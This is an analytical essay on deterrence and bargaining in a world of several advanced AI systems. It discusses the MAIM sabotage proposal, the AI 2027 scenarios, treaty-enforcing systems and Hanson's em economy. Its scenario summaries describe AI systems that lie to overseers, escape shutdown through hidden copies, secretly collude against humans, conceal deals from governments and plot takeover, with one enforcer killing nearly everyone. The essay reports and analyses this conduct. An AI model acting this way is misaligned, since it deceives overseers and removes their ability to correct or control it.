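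In Steve Jackson Games' *GURPS Reign of Steel*, players can take the role of the oppressed and fight back, according to the publisher's page. Like other role-playing settings, it needs factions that quarrel without destroying the planet, so it is poor evidence about how long a partition would last. Its causes of friction are more convincing, because most of them have also strained human treaties and they don't depend on the machines being cruel.

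### Sabotage as a deterrent

The eighteen AIs signed their treaty after all of them had become powerful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts earlier, when several states have advanced AI but none has superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

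Suppose one state is about to build a superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate every other state. Its rivals lose either way, so they have a strong reason to disable the project first. A state that foresees this should hold back, because a bid for dominance would waste its money.

Rivals have to watch for what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a state could make a decade of progress in a year. Rivals can look for signs of a recursion by breaking into a company's internal messages, its employees' phones or its buildings. The largest data centres are also easy to see from space.

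The threats escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, spoiling its training or making chips fail more often. Because training runs are unpredictable, the victim may not realise that anyone has interfered. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missiles or bombs, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state is supposed to make these steps known in advance, so that its rival can recognise a limited attack and back down before a worse one.

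A state could try to protect its project by building its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and would push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the sites during construction. The proposal includes agreements not to build such defences, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. It also recommends putting data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that rivals don't attack data centres that only run harmless chatbots.

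Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that already exists and are not calling for attacks. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will end with several states supervising a slow recursion together and sharing the benefits. If the plan works, the world stays multipolar because no state has a superintelligent system of its own. The plan is therefore a way to delay the situation in *Reign of Steel*, and offers much less guidance on managing it.

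### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it and can be confident of striking back. They find that sabotage lacks some of these features and may lack the others.

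In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that this criticism applies the wrong standard to MAIM, because MAIM works by prevention and doesn't require retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to dominance |
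| **Timing** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **What the target loses** | Its cities | At first, only the project |
| **What the deterring state must know** | Who attacked | How far the project has got |

Their reply answers the complaint about attribution well. A state that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start, even if it will never learn who did it. But to prevent a rival from gaining dominance, a government must know much more about where the rival's research is heading. It can usually tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded, but it has to guess whether a rival's research will lead to dominance in six months.

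### What a rival can see

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and describes the proposal as weakest on the three that concern red lines. A red line must be clear, others must be able to monitor it, and the forbidden result must be impossible to reach without crossing it. AI research becomes automated gradually, as models write more of the code and then choose more of the experiments, so a state can go a little further each month without giving its rivals one obvious reason to attack. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is gradual in this way.

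Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing its own successors would be recognisable, and that red lines can deter without being exact. Their example is that American generals have suggested they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said how devastating the attack would have to be, and no state has tested them. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy to argue that China may be too frightened to sabotage an American data centre if it thinks a cyberattack on the United States could lead to nuclear war. The example therefore supports vague threats in general, but makes a Chinese threat to sabotage American data centres harder to believe.

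AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which appeared in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, focuses on what spies could miss. Chips and data centres are easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. At least a dozen American laboratories are working on advanced models, many of them at several sites. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to train a model across many small facilities, or to hide a large one underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that current projects need enormous, hot buildings and fragile supply chains. This is a good answer for now, but it becomes weaker if training needs less hardware.

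False alarms could start a war. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the United States notices China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. Even good spies would make many such mistakes if real bids were rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large projects are real bids, and that spies correctly identify 90 percent of both the real bids and the harmless projects. They would raise 116 alarms, 18 about real bids and 98 about harmless projects. This is an argument for responding to an alarm with an inspection first, and for never bombing anything because of a single report.

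A rival may not have time to be cautious, though. It has to notice the recursion, convince its leaders and carry out an attack before the other side becomes too strong. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI notes that others think it could be too fast for anyone to respond, and MIRI would prefer much earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in one place. Climbing the escalation ladder also takes time, because a state may have to wait weeks to learn whether subtle sabotage has worked. A state could try the gentler options first if the recursion took six months, but with only six weeks it might have to choose between missiles and doing nothing.

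AI Frontiers also describes how fear of attack could reinforce itself. Each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to success, so each has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes this more likely, but attribute the danger to the race itself. A race without agreed threats or inspections would leave states just as poorly informed, with fewer ways to correct a mistake. This argument supports their transparency measures better than their threats, since states could in principle have inspections without promising to wreck each other's computers. But they doubt that states would accept inspections without the threats.

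### Whether sabotage is enough of a threat

The damage also has to be large enough to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observed that a state loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is attacked. Defying the threat then risks little more than obeying it, and might succeed.

Suppose a state spends 1 unit on a project, dominance is worth 100, and sabotage stops the project 90 percent of the time. The state has a 10 percent chance of winning 100, so its expected profit is still 9. To remove that profit, its rivals would have to make it lose a further 10 units if the project failed, ten times what it spent. They would need to attack something other than the project, and MIRI warns that such punishment is much more likely to escalate than attacks on the project alone. Real leaders may be more cautious than this calculation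 assumes, since a 90 percent chance of losing an enormous investment would deter many. But they may also be reckless if they believe a rival is about to dominate them.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would reach 90 percent, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both carry on more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja think that slowing a determined rival is still useful, because the rival has to spend money on protection, which shows its intentions.

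A delay may be enough to keep the world multipolar, even if it can't stop superintelligence. With monthly doubling, sabotage that set a project with a six-month lead back four months would cut its advantage from a factor of 64 to a factor of 4. Someone replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article makes a related point, that stealing the leader's model counts as an attack because it narrows the gap. Sabotage has to delay the leader more than the follower, because if both sides lose four months, as they might in those exercises, the gap stays the same.

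*the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that mutual sabotage never settles into a Nash equilibrium. This is mathematically too strong, since every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one. But the equilibrium may not be peaceful. If every state always stood ready to attack, nobody would race. But once nobody raced, states would stop standing ready to save the expense and risk, and racing would become attractive again. Games like this often have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, where each side acts unpredictably. States would then sometimes try to race and their rivals would sometimes attack them, which would be mathematically stable but still quite dangerous.

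### Deterring the systems themselves

States are fairly easy to threaten because they have cities, borders and leaders who want to stay alive. Most of the AIs in *Reign of Steel* are similarly exposed because they live in a host computer in a known city. Zaire, the exception, keeps its location secret because it destroyed its own backup, wrongly fearing that the backup was corrupted, and a single hit would now kill it. The others could easily deter Zaire if they found it, but this also gives Zaire a reason to attack anyone who seems to be looking.

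A threat to destroy an AI system achieves little when one hidden copy can continue its work, as Agent-4's escaped copies do in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI which escaped human control might spread copies across scattered data centres and pay for them with stolen money. They want states to prevent the release of such a system by guarding chips and models, rather than try to deter it, because they think deterrence works only when rational actors control the dangerous technology.

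Survival may not matter much to such a system. If it only wants to achieve some goal, it might accept the loss of most of its copies for a good chance of success. A rival could still deter it by threatening the goal. A system that wants to build telescopes would hesitate to attack if retaliation would destroy the factories it needed, even if it didn't mind being deleted. But the rival has to know what the system values, and a system that expects threats has a reason to hide this.

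Copies can also make peace more stable. During the Cold War, submarines allowed each side to wait because their missiles would survive a surprise attack. A system with secure backups likewise has less to fear from waiting than Zaire does, so it has less reason to strike first. But the backups would also protect it if its own attack failed, which makes striking less risky. They help on balance if no attack can be decisive, but mainly make an attempt less risky if one attack could remove every rival.

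Hardware is probably the best target for threats against a copyable system. A finished model can hide on a few chips, but training a successor or running millions of copies takes far more. Large data centres are visible and hard to protect, so rival systems might be able to stop one another from growing even if they could never destroy one another. This would give them something like the balance that Hendrycks and colleagues want between states. The balance would fail if a system found a way to become much more capable without much more hardware.

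Escalation would also be much faster. The ladder works only if leaders have time between attacks to understand a warning and back down. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "flash war", in which automated systems retaliate against each other before a person can step in, much as trading programs helped to crash the American stock market within minutes in 2010. They want humans to approve any serious attack. A state that follows this rule will respond more slowly than one that doesn't, so each side needs some assurance that the other is following it.

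Machines might be able to inspect each other more easily than states can. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine a rival's data centre and report only whether it obeys the agreed limits, without revealing secrets. The owners could wipe the AI's memory after each visit, which they can't do with a human inspector. Both sides would have to trust whoever built the AI, and neither is likely to accept one that the other side built alone.

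## Bargains enforced by a jointly built system

Rival systems that would never accept an inspector built by the other side might accept one they had built together. Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project end with rivals agreeing how to divide the available resources, then designing a new AI system, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. Consensus-1 controls more force than any of its makers, so none of them can break the deal later.

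### Two versions of Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*

The story of *AI 2027* splits in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals don't match what its makers want. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 soon advises most of the American government. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and the two agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country to build new weapons. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 is supposedly devoted to the good of both countries, but it actually combines the goals of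 the two AIs, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running under closer watch until researchers catch it lying about its work, then shuts it down and eventually builds an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. In July 2028, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and asks for an offer. Safer-4's side is stronger, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more. The two AIs jointly build this ending's version of Consensus-1, whose overriding duty is to enforce the treaty regardless of any later orders. Both countries replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. China's leaders know only about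 a public peace treaty, which Consensus-1 also enforces.

### Three systems make a deal

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* depicts a similar deal, reached by a more complicated route. After Chinese hackers steal Agent-4, DeepCent has its own system, Deep-1, study a copy. Deep-1 is also misaligned and secretly decides to co-operate with it. The two form one organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies, and Agent-4's research turns Deep-1 into the much more capable Deep-2.

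Meanwhile, the US government has Agent-4 and Elaris Labs' Elara-3 test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes confident that Agent-4 isn't, but Agent-4 confuses the evidence enough to leave human experts unsure. The President orders Agent-4 shut down anyway, and DeepCent freezes its copies as well. Agent-4 escapes oversight and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. The United States offers 15 percent of its AI computing power to countries that allow inspections, but more than a dozen others, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. Some put it in charge of weapons, while Deep-2 gains influence over much of China's military technology.

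In December 2027, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. American leaders have just regained the lead and are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 advises against ignoring them because Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of the pressure and don't fear retaliation the way people do. The United States limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure.

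Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped for a larger war. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and much of that chance depends on humans fighting one another. Waiting would worsen their odds, since America's computing power will soon put Elara-3 far ahead of them. So they contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. The three settle on 50 percent of space for Deep-2, 25 percent for Agent-4, and 25 percent for Elara-3 to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House, while the other two tell their host governments only about an arms-control treaty.

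### The year before the enforcer is ready

Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run nothing else will take nearly a year. Until then, governments use cruder methods. They shut down about 90 percent of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model. Inspectors can check both measures by looking at the equipment. The remaining 10 percent is a little less than the 13 percent that had been serving customers, so companies ration access and the economy suffers badly. The United States also needs mass surveillance to make sure Agent-4 isn't adding to its weapons.

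Intelligence agencies hope to keep hidden computing power below 5 percent of the total. An appendix to *AI 2027* suggests that a project with 5 percent as much computing power does research roughly 5 percent as fast, which might be tolerable for a short time. But that could still be fast, because OpenBrain in that forecast makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week with a fifth of the world's computing power. At a proportional rate, a hidden project with a quarter as much could make 13 years' worth of progress while everyone else waited a year for the new chips. It would probably do much worse in practice, because the hidden chips would be scattered across several countries and many small sites, but a determined cheat could still make considerable progress within the limit.

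By spring 2028, tamper-resistant devices on the servers let auditors check what the chips are doing, so companies can reconnect them. Consensus-1 starts running on the first of the new chips and, by the end of the year, runs on most of the world's AI chips. A speed limit on AI development then replaces the ban. According to the scenario, the interim measures work only because people had invested in the technology beforehand.

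*AI 2027* explains why breaking the deal becomes harder as the new chips spread. A country that defects after replacing 30 percent of its chips must fight those new chips as well as everything its rival has. If each country started with 100 units of strength, the defector would have 70 against 130.

A country that starts out stronger can defect safely for longer. Suppose it has *k* times its rival's strength and has replaced a fraction *f* of its chips, and that strength is proportional to chips. It can still win by defecting as long as

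*k*(1 − *f*) > 1 + *kf*, or *f* < (*k* − 1)/(2*k*).

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, so the United States could win until it had replaced 40 percent of its chips. China would be wise to keep its other means of deterrence until then. The threshold never rises above half, however strong the leading country is, and it comes sooner if that country replaces its most important chips first.

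### Why the first alliance needs no enforcer

Agent-4 and Deep-1 have no system like Consensus-1 to enforce their own alliance. Each would like to co-operate while it is useful and betray the other once it can seize power alone, but neither ever becomes able to do so.

At first, Agent-4 is more capable than Deep-1, but the people at DeepCent decide what runs on their servers, and they trust their own model more than an American one. Deep-1 expects to lose to the leading American system without help. After DeepCent freezes Agent-4, Deep-2 has access to China's military and Agent-4 has its host countries. If the allies have a 10 percent chance of winning together and would divide the prize two to one in Deep-2's favor, Deep-2 can expect about 6.7 percent of the prize and Agent-4 about 3.3 percent. Either would gain by leaving only if it could expect more alone.

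A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog asked why Agent-4 wouldn't immediately take over the combined organisation. The scenario's author replied that Deep-1 could probably persuade the humans to shut Agent-4 down, but conceded that a slower merger would have been more rational and that the bargaining might have gone differently.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives an everyday example of a promise that holds because of circumstances. Lending an expensive camera to a sibling feels safer than lending it to a stranger, because siblings will keep dealing with each other. The alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-2 is similar, and would weaken as soon as one no longer needed the other.

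Both sides of the December bargain know that the balance of power will change. Elara-3 may soon become superintelligent, and could then easily defeat Agent-4 and Deep-2 and keep everything. There is a smaller chance that Agent-4 and Deep-2 will develop decisive weapons first. The two sides therefore need a deal that doesn't rest on mutual need and will survive the change.

### How an enforcer makes promises believable

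A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because whoever made it cannot break it or would lose too much by breaking it. In Fearon's account of war, a rising power finds such promises hard to make because nothing binds it once it is stronger. *freeing thucydides*, a speculative essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this account to AI. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens an established one.

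According to the essay, even a country that is almost certain to win a war should prefer a settlement that reflects its strength and avoids the losses of fighting. Countries still go to war because they can't bind themselves to a settlement, and because they hide or misrepresent information that would help them find one. Inside a country, people can sign contracts with strangers because the government punishes those who break them. The American states went further and handed control of armed force to a new federal government. Rival great powers have never trusted a world body enough to do the same.

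The essay argues that systems negotiating a deal might trust an AI to enforce it if they had strong guarantees that the AI would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. They could train it together, inspect each other's internal workings or keep the new system in joint custody. These checks can be imperfect, as long as the parties expect to lose less with a flawed enforcer than with none.

One reader objected that higher stakes could make each side so afraid of losing that it fights before any agreement is ready. The essay accepts that rapid change makes commitments harder but says it also increases the pressure to negotiate. This answer seems incomplete, because pressure to negotiate doesn't make an enforcer quicker to build. In the 2026 scenario, the parties need a year of extremely expensive improvisation after they agree.

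An enforcer may also have interests of its own. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, a 2023 workshop paper, lists strategic behaviour by the mediator among the weaknesses of existing commitment methods and points to cryptographic systems that work without a central mediator. Such a system can release a digital payment when both sides have met the conditions, but it can't stop an army of drones. A deal about territory and weapons needs an enforcer with physical power, and nobody will be able to correct that enforcer if its makers get its goals wrong.

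### Merging goals or writing down shares

In the race ending, Consensus-1 has a mixture of the goals of the systems that built it, while in the slowdown ending and the 2026 scenario it enforces agreed terms. Two systems that merge their goals might get more from shared resources than from separate halves. For example, a laboratory could serve both a system that likes doing research and one that likes collecting information. The two systems would also have no border to guard.

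Merging two goals into a weighted sum can go badly wrong, though. Suppose the new system weights one parent's goal at 0.6 and the other's at 0.4, and each goal advances by the same amount for every unit of resources spent on it. A unit spent on the first goal adds 0.6 to the total and a unit spent on the second adds 0.4, so the new system would spend everything on the first goal and the second parent would get nothing.

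The parents could avoid this by giving each goal less weight the more it is satisfied, or by guaranteeing each a minimum share. The second solution is close to a treaty. A treaty is also simpler to enforce, because the enforcer can protect Agent-4's quarter of space without understanding what Agent-4 wants to do there.

### Is a quarter of space worth accepting?

Since Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of takeover at 10 percent, suppose that Elara-3's side would win a war with probability 0.9. Suppose also that it values resources linearly, so a quarter of space is worth a quarter as much as all of it, and that war would destroy a fraction *c* of the value of winning. War is then worth 0.9(1 − *c*) to Elara-3's side, and the deal is worth 0.25. The two are equal when

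0.9(1 − *c*) = 0.25,

which gives *c* ≈ 0.72. Accepting the deal makes sense only if war would destroy at least 72 percent of the value of winning. A war on Earth would do no damage to distant galaxies, so nearly all of this loss has to come from the deaths and destruction on Earth.

Even if war would be that bad, 25 percent is a poor result for the stronger side. A simple compromise would give each side what it expects from war plus half of what both save by avoiding it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would then get

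0.1(1 − *c*) + *c*/2,

or about 39 percent when *c* is 0.72. Their share under this rule never rises above 50 percent, however destructive the war, but in the scenario they get 75 percent.

Risk aversion makes the deal look more reasonable. A risk-averse party values each additional share less than the one before, so it prefers a safe quarter to a gamble on everything. One can represent this by making a share *x* worth *x*^*a*, where a lower *a* means more risk aversion. The deal is then worth accepting if

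0.25^*a* ≥ 0.9(1 − *c*).

| *a* | Value of a quarter of space, if all of it is worth 1 | Loss from war that justifies the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 72% |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 1/4 | 0.71 | 21% |
| 1/10 | 0.87 | 3% |

When *a* is below about 0.08, Elara-3's side should take the deal even if war wastes no resources. A value that low is quite plausible for people who mainly want humanity to survive and live well, since a quarter of the reachable universe is already more than they could imagine using. It makes less sense for anyone who thinks twice as many good lives are twice as valuable.

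In the scenario, Elara-3 wants to avoid conflict because of the death and destruction it would cause, and because it is as cautious as the people it represents. Agent-4 and Deep-2 know this and ask for more than their strength would justify. They are closer to risk-neutral, partly because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, and partly because they think whole galaxies are worth the risk of annihilation. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is far stronger than any of Agent-4's hosts.

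These reasons explain why Elara-3 would settle for a quarter, but not why it couldn't get more. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect at most 10 percent from a war, so they should accept anything better. In the second row of the table, with *a* at 1/2 and war destroying 44 percent of the value, a quarter leaves Elara-3's side no better off than fighting, so the other two take the whole benefit of peace. The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard solution to such problems, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. It would give Elara-3 about 55 percent here, even if war cost the other side nothing.

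Leskelä points out that the ability to bind oneself changes the game theory of bargaining, and this applies to threats as well as promises. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could get more by binding themselves to attack unless they received 75 percent. If Elara-3 believed the threat, it would have to choose between accepting 25 percent and going to war. But Elara-3 could bind itself first, to give away no more than, say, 30 percent. If each side bound itself without knowing about the other's commitment, they would end up in a war that neither wanted.

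A reader on the project's blog asked how the two AIs could prove their strength without exposing their secret weapons. The scenario's author answered that the AIs lose little by revealing the weapons, because they plan to attack at once if there is no deal, leaving Elara-3 no time to prepare. This makes it believable that they would attack if Elara-3 offered them nothing, but it is much harder to believe that they would turn down 30 percent for a one-in-ten chance of everything. Elara-3 seems to have bargained badly, unless it thought that making a counter-offer was too dangerous.

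### When the weaker side can't check the design

Gatlen, writing in 2025 about the race ending of *AI 2027*, doubts that Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI could build a successor together. A much less capable system can't tell whether its partner is designing the successor honestly. Gatlen compares this to the "lemon problem" in economics, in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay less for any of them. The weaker system would want a larger share to make up for the risk, and the stronger one might refuse to give it.

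Suppose the weaker system has a 10 percent chance of winning a war, and a dishonest successor would give it nothing. If it believes with probability *h* that the successor is honest, it should accept a share *s* only when

*hs* > 0.1.

It has to be more than 50 percent confident in the successor for a 20 percent share, but only about 13 percent confident for a 75 percent share. The terms in the 2026 scenario could therefore be generous partly to make up for distrust, although the scenario doesn't explain them that way.

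The race ending is the most vulnerable to this objection, since DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028 and Agent-5 is far beyond it by the middle of the year. The gap between the three systems in the 2026 scenario seems smaller. But many world leaders in that scenario accept Consensus-1 without understanding what it will enforce, and it eventually betrays them. According to the scenario, this happens partly because the leaders are far less intelligent than Agent-4 and Deep-2. An AI that far behind its rivals would presumably be just as easy to cheat.

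Gatlen also doubts that anyone could extract an AI's values and transplant them into a successor, because the values are bound up with the AI's whole architecture. Based on intuition, Gatlen guesses there is a 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this with over 99 percent accuracy. This is a serious problem for merged goals, but it matters less for a treaty with fixed shares, since the parties can write those down. *AI 2027* argues that once researchers know how to align a superintelligence to a company's rules, they can align one to a treaty. That is reasonable, but researchers would have to solve alignment first. In the 2026 scenario, the three AIs are still not entirely sure that Consensus-1 has adopted their resource deal as one of its goals.

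Designing and checking a successor would also take time, and in that time human overseers might become suspicious or another company might build a more capable system. The 2026 scenario's pause on AI research removes most of the danger that newer systems pose, as long as the improvised enforcement works.

### Deciding by lottery

Because of these difficulties, Gatlen suggests that the two AIs might prefer a lottery in which the loser is deleted, an idea credited to Alek Westover. Suppose that a war would leave Agent-5 in control 40 percent of the time, leave DeepCent's AI in control 10 percent of the time, and destroy both otherwise. The lottery would keep the four-to-one ratio between their chances without the risk of destroying both.

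| Outcome | War | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-5 takes control** | 40% | 80% |
| **DeepCent's AI takes control** | 10% | 20% |
| **Both are destroyed** | 50% | 0% |

Each AI doubles its chance of winning. They could still argue about the odds, because any lottery that gives Agent-5 between 40 and 90 percent is better than war for both of them. If they equally shared the 50 percentage points they had saved by avoiding war, the odds would be 65 to 35, which DeepCent's AI would prefer.

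If AIs settle a conflict by lottery, the winner keeps its own values, so nobody has to extract or merge values. *freeing thucydides* argues that even rational agents with mutually exclusive goals would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a damaging fight, unless they valued each other's losses for their own sake. If the goals allowed the resources to be divided, a risk-averse AI would prefer a guaranteed fifth of them to a 20 percent chance of getting them all.

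The AIs can make a fair draw by each choosing a secret number, sending the other a sealed version that can't be altered later, and then revealing it. The result depends on both numbers, so neither AI can control it. Making the loser comply is much harder. If Agent-5 loses, it can accept deletion or fight with a 40 percent chance of winning. If DeepCent's AI loses, it has a 10 percent chance if it fights and none if it complies. Whichever AI loses would do better to break the contract, and both can see this in advance. The loser could also keep a hidden copy of itself.

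Giving each AI the power to delete the other wouldn't help, because either could use it before the draw. Gatlen notes that no stronger third party exists to carry out the result. The AIs would have to build one and give it control of enough hardware to overpower either of them, which is most of the work of building Consensus-1. The lottery's enforcer would have simpler instructions, since it only has to delete the loser and hand over control to the winner, whereas Consensus-1 has to keep a treaty in force indefinitely.

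### How much the authors believe it

In comments published with the 2026 scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo calls its path from upheaval to a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He says the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a world war. He still takes the treaty seriously because similar events happen quite often in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. Those exercises show that people playing governments and AIs find such a deal natural, but they provide little evidence that real AIs could make one hold.

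The scenario's author thinks the deal could plausibly hold or fall through, and finds it hard to predict which is more likely. If it fell through, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would attempt their takeover. In the story the deal holds, largely because that branch was easier to model. The author is also more optimistic about alignment than most of the team. *AI 2027* compares forecasting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and says its slowdown ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in *AI 2027* that the slowdown ending was harder to write than the race ending.

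### Whether the result is still multipolar

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses this kind of arrangement as unification by treaty. *Superintelligence* (2020), an online summary of one of its chapters, describes two ways a world of several superintelligent systems could become a singleton. A second leap in technology could give one system a decisive strategic advantage, or the systems could unite by agreement, avoiding wars and arms races and sharing the resources of space. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 want a treaty because such a leap may soon let Elara-3 win without one. Agreement also has an advantage over conquest. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force can be costly and risky when its opponents have significant power.

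The race ending finishes with one system that has replaced its parents and has no rival, so its world is clearly no longer multipolar. The 2026 scenario is less clear because Deep-2, Agent-4 and Elara-3 all survive with their own goals and territory. But a singleton can contain many independent minds, and Consensus-1 can overrule any of the three that breaks the treaty. On Bostrom's definition, the multipolar period ends once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, about a year after the three systems make their deal.

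*freeing thucydides* also concludes that such agreements lead to a singleton. In its account, small deals would grow into larger ones because parties that have found an acceptable settlement would rather make it permanent than leave it open to challenge. The singleton could last indefinitely, since it wouldn't die and would face no outside rivals. Its makers might, however, choose to limit it to controlling armed force and leave matters such as culture alone.

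The treaty would be harder to enforce in space than on Earth. Consensus-1 begins with a majority of Earth's chips, but Deep-2 is entitled to half of everything beyond Earth and could eventually build far more computing power there. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a report of cheating and an order in reply would take over eight years to travel. Consensus-1 would need to send its own hardware with every expedition and stay stronger than the settlers wherever they went. If it failed, the three systems would become independent powers again, with far more resources to fight over than they had in 2027.

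## Markets, property and law among many systems

Consensus-1 enforces a deal that three systems negotiated directly. Billions of systems couldn't negotiate that way, because most of them would never deal with most of the others. They would have to rely on prices, contracts and general laws to settle much of what a few systems can settle through diplomacy.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes such a world in unusual detail. Its workers are brain emulations, or "ems", computer models of particular human brains with the original people's habits and skills. A typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed but isn't superintelligent, and Hanson assumes that nobody can redesign ems beyond a limited set of tweaks. Econlib's review calls the book "hard social science fiction" because Hanson tries to stay consistent with known economics, as hard science fiction writers do with physics.

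### Why wages fall to the cost of a copy

Anyone with spare hardware can copy a willing em, and the copy starts with all of the original's training. Suppose that hardware, power and cooling for one em cost $2 an hour, and that employers spend a total of $100,000 an hour on a certain kind of engineering, however many ems do the work.

| Ems doing the work | Hourly wage | Left after running costs |
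|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $98 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $8 |
| 40,000 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| 50,000 | $2 | $0 |

Another copy is worth making as long as it earns more than it costs, so copying continues until there are 50,000 copies. The share of employers' spending that goes to owners of hardware and power rises from 2 percent to 100 percent. Human engineers avoid this because raising and training another engineer takes more than twenty years.

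The ems would be much better off if they all agreed to stop at 10,000. But any clan that secretly made one more copy would gain nearly $8 an hour. Hanson thinks that strong global regulation of copying could keep wages up, but it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. A few ems refusing on principle wouldn't help, because copies of one willing em can fill every vacancy.

Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once companies have scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful tweaks. In the example, wages could range from $2 to $8. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), raises the question of whether ems would earn 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence. At 50 percent, an em could spend a third of its income on things other than survival, so the difference affects how much of its human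 character it could afford to keep.

One benefit of low wages is that they make slavery nearly pointless. An owner who takes an em's whole $2 wage and spends $2 to run it makes no profit.

### Clans, police and rulers

All the copies of one person form a clan, and most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. Ems trust their clans more than people trust their families, so clans borrow money, accept liability and bargain as units. This partly solves the problem of punishing an offender that can copy itself and move elsewhere. Ems can usually verify whom they are dealing with, and a clan that is liable for its members has a reason to control them.

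The law also has tools that human courts lack. A police force can copy an officer, let the copy search private records and report only any crimes it finds, and then delete it. Archived copies of a suspect can show what the suspect knew at the time.

Hanson leaves open whether this world will be peaceful. Poverty makes ems more likely to fight, though age makes them less so, and large cities probably mean fewer small wars but more big ones. Strong central rulers can also keep power more easily than among humans, because they can run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive jobs with copies of themselves.

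Hanson's assumption that nobody can improve an em very much is the main obstacle to a single ruler. If one clan could make itself even 1 percent better than the others at every job, with the same running costs, it could underbid them everywhere. Free competition among superintelligent systems that can redesign themselves might therefore end with one winner, unless something else kept the market open.

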